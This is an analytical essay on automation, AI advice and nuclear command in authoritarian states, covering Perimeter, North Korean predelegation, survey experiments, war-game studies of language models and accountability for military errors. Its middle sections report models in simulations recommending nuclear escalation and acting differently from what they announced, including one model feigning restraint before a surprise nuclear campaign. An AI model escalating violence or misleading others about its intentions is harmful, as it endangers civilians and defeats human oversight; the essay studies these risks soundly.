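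Soviet political control of nuclear weapons was weaker than it looked. Blair wrote that the military establishments in both Moscow and Washington had all the codes they needed to order an all-out attack, although many people believed that only the presidents had them. In August 1991, plotters who included the defence minister isolated Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. The officers who looked after his nuclear briefcase, which linked him to the launch system, came from the General Staff. After this episode, a ruler might well want fewer officers involved in launch orders, but an automated system would not protect him from his generals if they could activate it.

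Perimeter may even have been meant to restrain the leadership. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which Yarynich and another Russian source, Zheleznyakov, say it was designed to keep an overeager Soviet leader from launching too early. If he knew that retaliation was certain, he could wait to see whether a warning was real. The system's secrecy makes this more believable, because a system meant to frighten American leaders would have worked better if they had known about it. Still, people who worked on such a system have an obvious reason to remember it as a safeguard against a hasty launch.

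### Petrov and the arithmetic of false alarms

On 26 September 1983, before Perimeter entered service, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the computer was wrong and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation, though they too might have doubted it.

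Thumfart's argument that democracies benefit from soldiers who think for themselves has to account for Petrov, a Soviet officer who thought for himself. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust the machine, or that a government confident in its software might remove the post. Such software would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there have been almost no real ones.

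The rarity of real attacks also means that nearly all alarms will be false. Suppose an early-warning system produces one false alarm a year, the yearly chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000, and the system never misses an attack. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that a given alarm is real is then

0.001 / (0.001 + 1) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. A system that never misses an attack would therefore be wrong almost every time it sounded. The table shows what would improve the odds.

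| Assumptions | Real attacks expected | False alarms expected | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.001 a year | 1 a year | 0.1% |
| Sensors with 100 times fewer false alarms | 0.001 a year | 0.01 a year | 9% |
| Original sensors, plus a separate check that catches 999 false alarms in 1,000 | 0.001 a year | 0.001 a year | 50% |
| Original sensors during a crisis, with a 10% chance of attack that month | 0.1 in the month | 0.083 in the month | 55% |

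Better sensors help less than one might expect, because even with only one false alarm a century, ten out of eleven alarms would be false. A second check works very well if it is independent of the first, but two sensors that share a software flaw could fail together.

The rule for firing on the unknown ship applies here too. In the starting case, a government that launches as soon as it gets a warning must think that failing to launch during a real attack is about 1,000 times worse than starting a nuclear war by mistake, and it is hard to imagine anything that much worse. In the crisis month, it would only have to think it about 0.8 times as bad. A ruler will therefore be most tempted to automate in a crisis, even though nearly half of the alarms would still be false.

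These figures also show how much the risk of a mistaken launch depends on people in Petrov's position. If officers catch 99 of every 100 false alarms, one false alarm a year leads to a mistaken launch about once a century. If automation bias causes them to catch only 90, a mistaken launch happens about once a decade.

Perimeter was much safer in this respect than a machine that launches on a warning. It required both nuclear explosions and a loss of communications, so a false warning like the one in 1983 could not have set it off alone. But it could still have misread other events. One of RAND's three main scenarios for an inadvertent nuclear conflict is Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, falsely indicating an attack.

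### What North Korea has written down

North Korea has published two provisions on what should happen if an enemy attacks its leadership. The first, in a law of September 2022, requires a nuclear strike to be launched "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the leader's command and control. The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance" (quoted in Davenport, 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). The same law gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

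The second provision is Article 89 of the revised constitution, which South Korea's government released in May 2026. It gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim, who may delegate authority to use them to the state nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) translates the key word as "may" in its comparison of the old and new texts, but elsewhere says that Kim "should" delegate. 38 North's *Quick Take* also treats delegation as optional.

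News stories that say the new constitution orders an automatic strike if Kim dies have merged the two provisions. The word "automatically" comes from the 2022 law, and it may only mean that officers would carry out an existing plan without waiting for a new order. The constitution gives Kim a power that he can choose not to use. Neither text mentions AI. Kim called for developing AI for national defence at a party congress in 2026, but no public information links this to launch orders.

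That plan would leave much to officers' judgment. Perimeter checked for explosions, but the North Korean law requires only that an attack endanger the leader's control, and someone would have to decide when that had happened. If jamming cut Kim off for an hour during a conventional war, a commander might conclude that the condition had been met.

The two provisions look like strong evidence against the retention view, because a personalist ruler has publicly said that others may launch his nuclear weapons. The Institute for the Study of War links this delegation to South Korean plans for precision strikes on North Korea's missile launchers and leaders. It also notes that mobile launchers hidden in remote areas could lose contact with Pyongyang. 38 North says the article probably describes wartime plans that have existed for years.

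But Kim risks little by announcing a plan, and the announcement may discourage an enemy from trying to kill him whether or not he has given anyone real authority. The institute says it is unclear whether he would delegate in practice. According to Arceneaux, a party body manages the warheads in peacetime, and there is no evidence of coded locks on them. Once Kim released the warheads, little except loyalty or fear would stop his officers from using them, so he has good reason to delay their release as long as he dares.

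### Iranian units acting on advance orders

The 2026 war in Iran offers some evidence of how predelegation works in practice, though with conventional weapons. On 1 March, early in the American and Israeli air campaign, an Al Jazeera interviewer pressed Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, about attacks on Gulf states. According to Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026), he said that the attack on Oman "was not our choice" and that military units were now independent, somewhat isolated, and following general instructions "given to them in advance". Iran International's *Iran military units acting independently, Foreign Minister says* (2026) carried the same statement.

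Oman had served as an intermediary in recent nuclear talks between Iran and the United States. If Araghchi was telling the truth, units following old instructions hit a country that Iran had good reason to spare. People writing orders before a war cannot know which countries the government will need as friends once it has begun, and a machine following those orders would have the same problem.

Araghchi also had a motive to blame the units, since this allowed Iran to disown an embarrassing attack. He added that the government had told the armed forces to be careful about their targets, so some orders were apparently getting through. Part of the leadership also remained. Long-serving commanders of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime, were still at the top in mid-March, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 16,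 2026* (2026). Araghchi's statement is reasonable evidence that Iran had issued advance orders, but weak evidence that they caused the attack on Oman.

Advance orders also did not guarantee that soldiers would obey them. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, March 24, 2026* (2026) relays an Israeli military claim that some missile crews had refused to go to launch sites because they feared Israeli strikes. The claim comes from Iran's enemy, but if it is true, it shows why machines would appeal to a ruler who doubts that his men will fight. Neither Araghchi's remarks nor the Israeli claim involves AI.

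### Do automated threats work?

Perimeter was meant for retaliation, but a ruler might also use automation to make threats more credible. If Russia invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear war unless NATO stayed out, NATO might expect Vladimir Putin to back down, because carrying out the threat could destroy Russia. If he had handed the decision to a computer that would launch even at that risk, he could no longer back down, and NATO would have more reason to believe the threat.

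Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on the British public and members of parliament (MPs). They all read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Humans kept control of the launch in one version, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order.

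In the first study, each participant read only one version, which included a sentence stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second study left out that sentence in case its strong wording had produced the effect. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
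|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would launch if NATO intervened | Up 12.3 points | Up | No clear change, about 39% in both versions |
| Support for intervening anyway | Down | Down, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
| Belief that Russia might launch by accident | Up more than 13 points | Up | No clear change |

A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), describes the effects, of 9 to 13 percentage points, as "meaningful but modest". Automation alone did not make most people give in or stand firm. In the first study, between 42 and 47 per cent supported intervening, depending on the version.

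In theory, automation makes people back down by making the threat more believable, but the MPs were more willing to back down without finding it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for giving way to an unprecedented machine. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. Seeing both versions may also have encouraged MPs to treat the automated threat as more serious, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research supporting this kind of design.

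The scenario also assumed that a government would know whether Putin had turned the system on. In practice, finding out would be hard, because he would have every reason to bluff. Russia is unlikely to prove its claim by sharing the software, because an enemy could search it for weaknesses. Russia also has not made the kind of public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons that the United States, China, Britain and France have made, so making the threat would not break one.

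### Does distrust make the threat more credible?

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that claims of automation may be more credible from autocracies "known not to trust their military". Their experiment provides no evidence for this, because every participant read about the same ruler and the scenario did not vary how much he trusted his generals.

If a ruler has purged his commanders, foreign governments can see why he might prefer a machine to them, so they may believe him when he says he has built one that can launch nuclear weapons without him. But they also know that he dislikes giving up control, and the purges could equally persuade them that he would never allow such a launch.

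Distrust also affects the threat that he could make without a machine. Suppose that foreign leaders see a 40 per cent chance that a ruler would order a strike. If they expect his officers to obey nine times in ten, the chance of a launch is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If they expect the officers to obey only half the time, it is 0.20. Now he announces that he has automated the launch. Suppose they think there is a 25 per cent chance that this is true, and that a real machine would certainly fire. (All these numbers are invented.)

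| | Reliable officers | Unreliable officers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a launch without the announcement | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Chance of a launch after the announcement | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Gain | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The ruler with unreliable officers gains more from automation, so he has a stronger incentive to try it or to pretend that he has. But his threat is still less credible than the other ruler's, and would become more credible only if foreign leaders thought there was at least a 40 per cent chance that he was telling the truth, compared with 25 per cent for the other ruler. Schwartz and Horowitz could be right only if a ruler's distrust of his army makes his claim to have built a machine considerably easier to believe.

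Researchers could test this by repeating the British experiment but telling half the participants that Putin had recently purged his generals. They could also leave out the confirmation by intelligence agencies, so that participants had to decide for themselves whether the machine existed.

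## Whether AI advice and speed make escalation more likely

A ruler who lets only humans order launches could still end up at war because of AI. Suppose the unknown ship approaching the naval base is a frigate from a country with which relations are already bad. The software on shore might recommend firing when a warning would do. It might misclassify the frigate's turn as an attack, and a tired officer might believe it. The two sides' automated defences might start firing on each other before anyone in either capital knew. Or a third country might fake a trawler's position signals to make it look like a warship. These dangers need different remedies. For example, a well-trained officer can reject bad advice but cannot interrupt an exchange of fire that lasts three seconds.

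### Advice that favours force

Researchers test the advice of language models by putting them in invented crises. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight simulated countries. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated at first but chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. Those models are long out of date, so newer experiments are a better guide.

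In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, and their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

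| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| All-out nuclear war | Never | Chose it once | Reached it twice by accident |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use every time and won three-quarters of its games. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act, and this turned two of GPT-5.2's choices into all-out war. (Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself, but states explicitly in the main text that it did not.)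 No model made even a minimal concession, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

The rules explain part of this. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. A model that made a concession while its opponent escalated would therefore lose territory. Payne's percentages also include every choice at or above the level of tactical nuclear use, which seems to include threats of a larger strike, so the models may have fired nuclear weapons less often than the percentages suggest.

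But the same rules applied with and without deadlines, so the rules cannot explain why GPT-5.2 changed so much. Time pressure probably can, although Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. An army that tested a model without time pressure might therefore wrongly conclude that the model's advice would be cautious in a crisis. The games are much weaker evidence of how often a real AI adviser would recommend nuclear weapons, since it would be answering a commander's questions and nobody would be scoring it on territory.

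Payne's earlier work shows how much the set-up matters. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models could negotiate, match an opponent's move or escalate, and they escalated only once in more than 700 decisions, though they took more risks when the scenario described them as losing. Payne concluded at the time that Rivera's warning was simplistic. The two sets of results are compatible if models have no fixed tendency to use force but become more likely to use it when they are losing and running out of time.

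*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to how a military staff might use a model, by describing a situation and asking for a recommendation from a fixed list. The researchers, from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios. In 76 of these, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. The researchers put different real countries in that role and asked every question five times, which gave them about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

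In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Less than 2 per cent of each model's answers recommended nuclear use.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A staff officer who knows what his ruler wants to hear could ask the same question repeatedly and report only the answer that suits. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five in a particular crisis, an officer who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once.

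The models' advice also depended on the country they were advising. They recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. But the ranking did not separate democracies from autocracies. France was close to Russia, and China was slightly below Britain. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of these differences may be reasonable, because states have different nuclear doctrines, and some answers about China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show that the models are more warlike than officers. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a war game between the United States and China. The models, which are also outdated now, were more aggressive than the experts.

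Most of this research is in English, which Chinese or Russian military staff would probably not use. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine rounds of a worsening dispute and asked for a decision in the tenth, changing only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese. An army that relied on English-language safety tests could badly misjudge the advice its officers would get.

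### People who accept bad advice

Bad advice does harm only if someone acts on it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested when people do so in an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including city-dwellers in China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Most of the time, they then saw a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random, and the researchers described its source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

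People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after about 20 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with somewhat more experience and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little experience makes people overconfident, while more experience teaches them what AI gets wrong. This is plausible, but changing an answer is not always a mistake, because the AI was often right. These figures also combine all nine countries, so they do not show whether people in China and Russia respond differently from people in democracies.

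Soldiers may be better than the public at rejecting wrong advice from an AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages are of all trials in these rounds, including ones in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as sex and knowledge of AI.

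Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust of AI is the more common problem. This figure is less convincing because it seems to include cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed with them. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them, which makes roughly 524 trials, close to the 516 counted in the study.

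Both kinds of mistake have killed people. In 2003, errors by the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

The cadets' results are encouraging for armies that train their officers well, though the study cannot prove that training made the difference. A ruler who restricts training because he fears a coup may end up with officers more like the general public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the source of the advice had been extensively tested. This is sensible if the claim is true, but in an army whose officials exaggerate test results, it would lead careful officers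 to trust bad software.

Orders can make officers defer to software, just as automation bias can. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to check Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Training officers to question the software will achieve little if their ruler tells them to follow it.

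### Reactions too fast to stop

Even good advice and alert officers are of little use if the fighting is too fast for them. Suppose two automated defence systems each answer an attack with 10 per cent more force than they received. (The numbers are invented.) After n exchanges, the level of force has grown by a factor of

1.1ⁿ

so it doubles in about 7 exchanges and grows tenfold in about 24. If each exchange takes a day, the two governments have more than three weeks to notice and call each other. If each takes ten seconds, they have four minutes. Had the engineers set both systems to answer with 10 per cent less force, the fighting would have died out at any speed. Speed is dangerous here mainly because it leaves no time to correct a bad setting.

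Fear of losing quickly could make war more likely before anyone has fired. Horowitz argues that a government that expects to lose a conventional war very quickly may prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning, or authorize its commanders in advance to use them. Its leaders would also have to rely more on snap judgements. He acknowledges that there is too little evidence so far to show how AI will affect nuclear stability.

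Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, apply a similar argument to smaller wars that draw in great powers. They think such wars stayed contained during the Cold War partly because leaders had hours to decide and the superpowers could keep some distance from the forces they armed. AI might remove both safeguards. They judge it only "somewhat likely" that this would raise the risk of a great-power war, basing that judgment on past cases and other people's research, not on measurements.

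### Signals that an enemy has faked

An enemy can also cause a bad decision by corrupting the information that software reads. The PLA, for example, has requested software that forecasts unrest from news and social media, and CSET has warned about systems that rely on such open sources. Anyone with enough fake accounts can add to the social media posts this software reads without breaking into a military network.

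The kind of deception to expect depends on who is behind it. A state planning an attack wants its target's early-warning software to report that all is calm. It has little reason to fake signs of its own attack, because the target's ruler might then strike first. A third party that wants two other states to fight has more reason to fake alarming signs, and Horowitz includes third parties among those who might hack or fool early-warning software. Enemies might also tamper with the software's training data.

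An enemy may not need fake data to mislead software that predicts his behaviour from his past conduct, because he controls that conduct. In Payne's games, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake, but once it moved into the lower nuclear levels it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents failed to adapt, although they could see its record. In another game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign on the nineteenth. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 so often failed to carry out its threats. Payne cannot tell whether GPT-5.2 planned this, but a human enemy could do it deliberately.

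### What authoritarian rule adds

All of this could happen to a democracy, but authoritarian rulers have usually removed some of the people who might prevent it. An officer who thinks the software is wrong may keep quiet if his army has just lost most of its senior generals to purges. This differs from automation bias because he doubts the software but is afraid to say so. An experiment in which nobody risks prison would not detect the problem. Fear does not always keep officers quiet, however. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a computer warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm.

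Rulers also differ in what they risk by losing a war. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks compared how often different kinds of regime start military conflicts. Where a civilian party elite can punish the leader, he has reason to avoid wars he might lose, and Weeks found such regimes no more belligerent than democracies. Personalist rulers, who face no such elite, started more conflicts. Juntas did too, which Weeks attributes to officers' greater readiness to use force.

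Saddam Hussein lost the Gulf War in 1991 and ruled for another twelve years, while Argentina's junta replaced its president, Leopoldo Galtieri, within days of losing the Falklands War in 1982. Saddam's survival is consistent with the finding by Geddes and colleagues that most personalist leaders face exile, prison or death after their fall, because that finding covers only what happens once they lose power. Weeks is concerned with whether anyone can remove them for a failed war.

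If Weeks is right, aggressive AI advice is most dangerous when it reaches a personalist ruler, because nobody around him can veto it and he can expect to survive a mistake. A party elite offers some protection, but only while it can act against its leader. Xi's removal of most of the Central Military Commission has probably weakened that protection in China. This is an inference from wars that leaders started without AI advice, and nobody has tested whether such advice changes the pattern.

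### How AI might calm a crisis

AI could also help prevent wars. Horowitz points out that software that recognises a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to decide how to respond. In another invented example, a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and a crew needs 12 minutes to detect and confirm the launch. If software could do this in 4 minutes, the ruler would have 26 minutes left instead of 18. The extra time makes a mistaken war less likely only if he uses it to check the warning. If he plans to launch as soon as the software confirms an attack, faster software only makes him launch sooner.

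Horowitz also thinks that many warnings about AI assume that armies are careless, when armies want their systems to work. This is a good reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, but a weaker one where officers are afraid to tell the ruler that a system has failed its tests.

Another argument for AI is that machines don't feel the fear that can drive a leader to strike first or the pride that can stop him from backing down. But fear also restrains people. Payne suggests that it shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis, and that models may lack it. Language models can also reason like a proud leader, whether or not they feel pride. In one of Payne's games, Claude justified a massive nuclear escalation by arguing that otherwise "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". Claude may only have been playing its part, since Payne's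 instructions described leaders who cared about credibility and prestige. But a real ruler's staff could easily give an AI adviser similar instructions.

| | AI is more likely to calm a crisis if | AI is more likely to worsen a crisis if |
|---|---|---|
| Time gained from faster warning | The ruler uses it to check the warning | The ruler uses it to launch sooner |
| Testing | Testers repeat each question, in the army's own language and under time pressure | Testers ask once, in English and without a deadline |
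| Officers | They know what the software gets wrong and can safely say so | They have little experience of AI or fear punishment |
| Automated responses | They are weaker than the attack they answer | They are stronger than the attack they answer |
| Sources of data | They are independent and hard to fake | Outsiders can add to most of them |
| Cost of losing a war | Other leaders can remove the ruler | Nobody can remove the ruler |
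| Nuclear forces | The ruler is confident that enough would survive a first strike | He thinks AI has helped his enemy to find them |

The last condition depends partly on what the enemy does with AI. Drones and software that combines data from many sensors might let it track mobile missile launchers almost continuously. Horowitz doubts that this would be enough to destroy them, because they could move before a strike arrived. But a ruler who believed, even wrongly, that the enemy could destroy his launchers might fire his missiles early for fear of losing them.

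## Who answers for errors, and whether rules can bind closed governments

Suppose the officer at the naval base fires on the unknown ship because software has labelled it hostile, and it turns out to be a ferry. A court might convict someone, the ruler might blame someone regardless of the law, and engineers might find and repair the fault. A government can do any of these without the others. For example, it can jail the officer without repairing the software.

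### What a commander must have known

Under a doctrine in the law of war called command responsibility, senior officers can be held accountable for crimes they did not order. In the version that the International Criminal Court (ICC) applies, a commander is guilty of crimes committed by forces under his effective control if he knew about them, or should have known in the circumstances, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

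This is hard to prove even without AI. In 2016 the ICC convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba of crimes his militia committed in the Central African Republic. Two years later the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it is for a distant commander to investigate his troops.

Civilian leaders can escape liability more easily than military commanders, because a prosecutor has to show that they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The ICC's 2023 arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin, over the deportation of Ukrainian children, relies partly on this rule. A ruler whose frightened officials bring him only good news may therefore have a legal defence. In any case, China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the United States do not belong to the court.

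Software also makes commanders harder to prosecute, because command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a program cannot commit one. An officer who attacks a ferry he honestly believes is a warship probably hasn't committed one either, since the ICC generally treats an attack on civilians as a war crime only if the attacker meant to hit civilians. The prosecutor would have to charge the commander over his own decision to rely on the software.

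What the commander should have known then depends on what anyone could know about the software. Suppose tests show that it labels 2 per cent of civilian ships as hostile, and it is about to assess 100 of them. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

So the commander can be fairly sure that the software will mislabel some ship, yet he has no reason to suspect an error with this ferry. If the software is opaque, the 2 per cent error rate may not hold outside the tests, and there may be no way to tell afterwards why it picked the ferry. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that the commander should have foreseen the mistake, or that any given precaution would have prevented it.

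Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any gap in accountability comes from the choices of institutions, not from the nature of AI. On this view, a commander who uses a system he cannot understand is already at fault, because the law requires commanders to foresee, within reason, what their weapons will do. It has never required the weapons themselves to have intentions. Filler compares such a commander to the captain of an American warship, who answers for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. Software can also log what it considered and which options it rejected, a fuller record than anyone can recover from a tired officer's memory.

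This is a good answer where someone other than the commander can read the log and act on it. In a dictatorship, though, the log belongs to the ruler, and nobody can relieve him of command. The comparison is also more useful for discipline than for criminal law, because a navy can remove a captain without proving a crime.

The *PLA Daily* articles that Lim studied take a position close to Filler's, that only a human can bear responsibility for war. They don't specify whom the commander answers to. If Xi makes more decisions himself while official doctrine still holds "the commander" responsible, officers may have to answer for choices that Xi or his software made.

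### Blaming the machine, its builders or the officer

Few courts can hold a ruler accountable, but he still has to explain disasters to his allies, his public and foreign governments. If he blames the software, nobody close to him suffers. Filler calls AI used in this way a "synthetic scapegoat". Filler mainly worries about leaders who persuade themselves that a forecast left them no choice, but a ruler could also give others that excuse without believing it.

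The excuse would mean admitting that he does not control his own weapons, which is awkward for someone whose authority rests on being in control. It also would not free his government from paying compensation, because under the law of war a state is responsible for what its armed forces do.

When a military AI system makes an error, an authoritarian leader might prefer to accuse its builders of sabotage. The accusation makes him look strong, and he may even believe it, since he has good reason to fear his engineers. But engineers who have seen a colleague go to prison over a bug will be slow to report the next one.

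A dictator can also punish the officer who approved the attack. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Filler warns that senior leaders can push accountability down the ranks by pleading ignorance or lack of control. Keeping a human in the loop gives such leaders most of the machine's speed while still leaving them someone to punish. A dictator's insistence on human approval is therefore weaker evidence for the retention view than it seems.

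None of this repairs the fault, and an unrepaired fault is worse in software than in a person because every copy of the software has it. A careless officer endangers only what is in front of his own battery. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 air-defence batteries run the same program and a bug gives each a 1 per cent chance a year of firing on an airliner. On average, this will happen once a year, or about ten times in a decade if the government hides the cause from its engineers. If the engineers can find the cause and correct every copy after the first disaster, they may prevent any more.

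A ruler could try to hide an error and still fix its cause by investigating in secret. This might work, since an army can fix its software without publicity. But investigators need an honest account from the crew, who may expect prison for giving one, and other crews need to be warned about the fault before the correction reaches them.

### An airliner over Tehran and a car in Kabul

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq to avenge General Qassem Soleimani. It expected the Americans to retaliate but did not close its airspace. Shortly after 6 a.m., an air-defence unit of the Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, which had just taken off from Tehran, and killed all 176 people on board.

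According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign its radar, so its directions were off by about 107 degrees. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, got no answer and fired without the approval his orders required. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who led the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had about ten seconds to decide.

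For three days Iranian officials blamed a technical fault in the aircraft. The New York Times later reported that Guards commanders had kept the truth from President Hassan Rouhani until 10 January, and that he then threatened to resign unless they admitted it. By then Canada's prime minister had said that intelligence pointed to an Iranian missile, and a video of the missile striking the aircraft had spread online. Iran admitted the error on 11 January, and it also arrested someone over the video.

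Hajizadeh publicly accepted responsibility but kept his post until Israel killed him in 2025. In April 2023 an Iranian military court convicted ten people. It said the commander of the launcher had disobeyed orders and sentenced him to 13 years in prison. The other nine received between one and three years. Relatives of the victims called the trial a sham. In 2021 a Canadian judge had ruled that the attack was an intentional act of terrorism, in a case that Iran did not defend, but a Canadian government team that examined the evidence found no sign that Iran had planned it. In 2023 Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain took Iran to the International Court of Justice.

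On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, the US military fired a drone missile at a white Toyota because officers mistakenly believed it was carrying an Islamic State bomb. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group.

The Pentagon's first account was no more accurate than Iran's. Officials said they had stopped an imminent attack, and the country's top general, Mark Milley, called the strike righteous. The New York Times later sued the military and obtained documents showing that analysts had concluded within hours that the missile had killed children. On 10 September the newspaper published a reconstruction of Ahmadi's day, and a week later the Pentagon admitted that the strike was a tragic mistake. An Air Force inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the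 law of war.

| | Flight PS752 | Kabul strike |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About ten seconds, by Hajizadeh's account | About eight hours of watching the car |
| Time to admission | 3 days | 19 days |
| Legal liability | Ten convictions in a military court | No prosecutions |
| Political blame | The launcher's crew and their immediate superiors took most of it | Senior officers apologised, and the Pentagon punished nobody |
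| Learning | A published technical report, which Canadian investigators said barely explained the underlying causes | A review, and in 2022 a new policy on preventing civilian harm |

Iran admitted its error sooner and punished more people than the United States did, so the two cases do not fit a simple contrast between open and closed governments. The source of the pressure matters more. Iran had shot down a foreign airliner full of people bound for Canada, and other governments had their own evidence. Iran's denial might have succeeded if the missile had hit an Iranian lorry. In the American case the pressure came from reporters and a lawsuit, though the victims were poor people in a country that US forces were leaving. Lessons can still be lost, as when the Pentagon moved in 2025 to close the office at the centre of its new policy.

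AI made neither decision. Flight PS752 shows that an air-defence crew can misread a system they set up wrongly, and that a government can largely confine punishment to the people most directly involved in the firing. A program that compared the radar picture with the position the airliner was broadcasting might have exposed the misalignment. Kabul shows that people can still see what they expect to see when they have hours to check, so keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee that errors will be caught.

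### What governments have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no legal force and does not define control, so software could detect an attack, judge it to be real and recommend a response. Even a system like Russia's Perimeter might comply because it has duty officers in a bunker, though Russia has made no such commitment.

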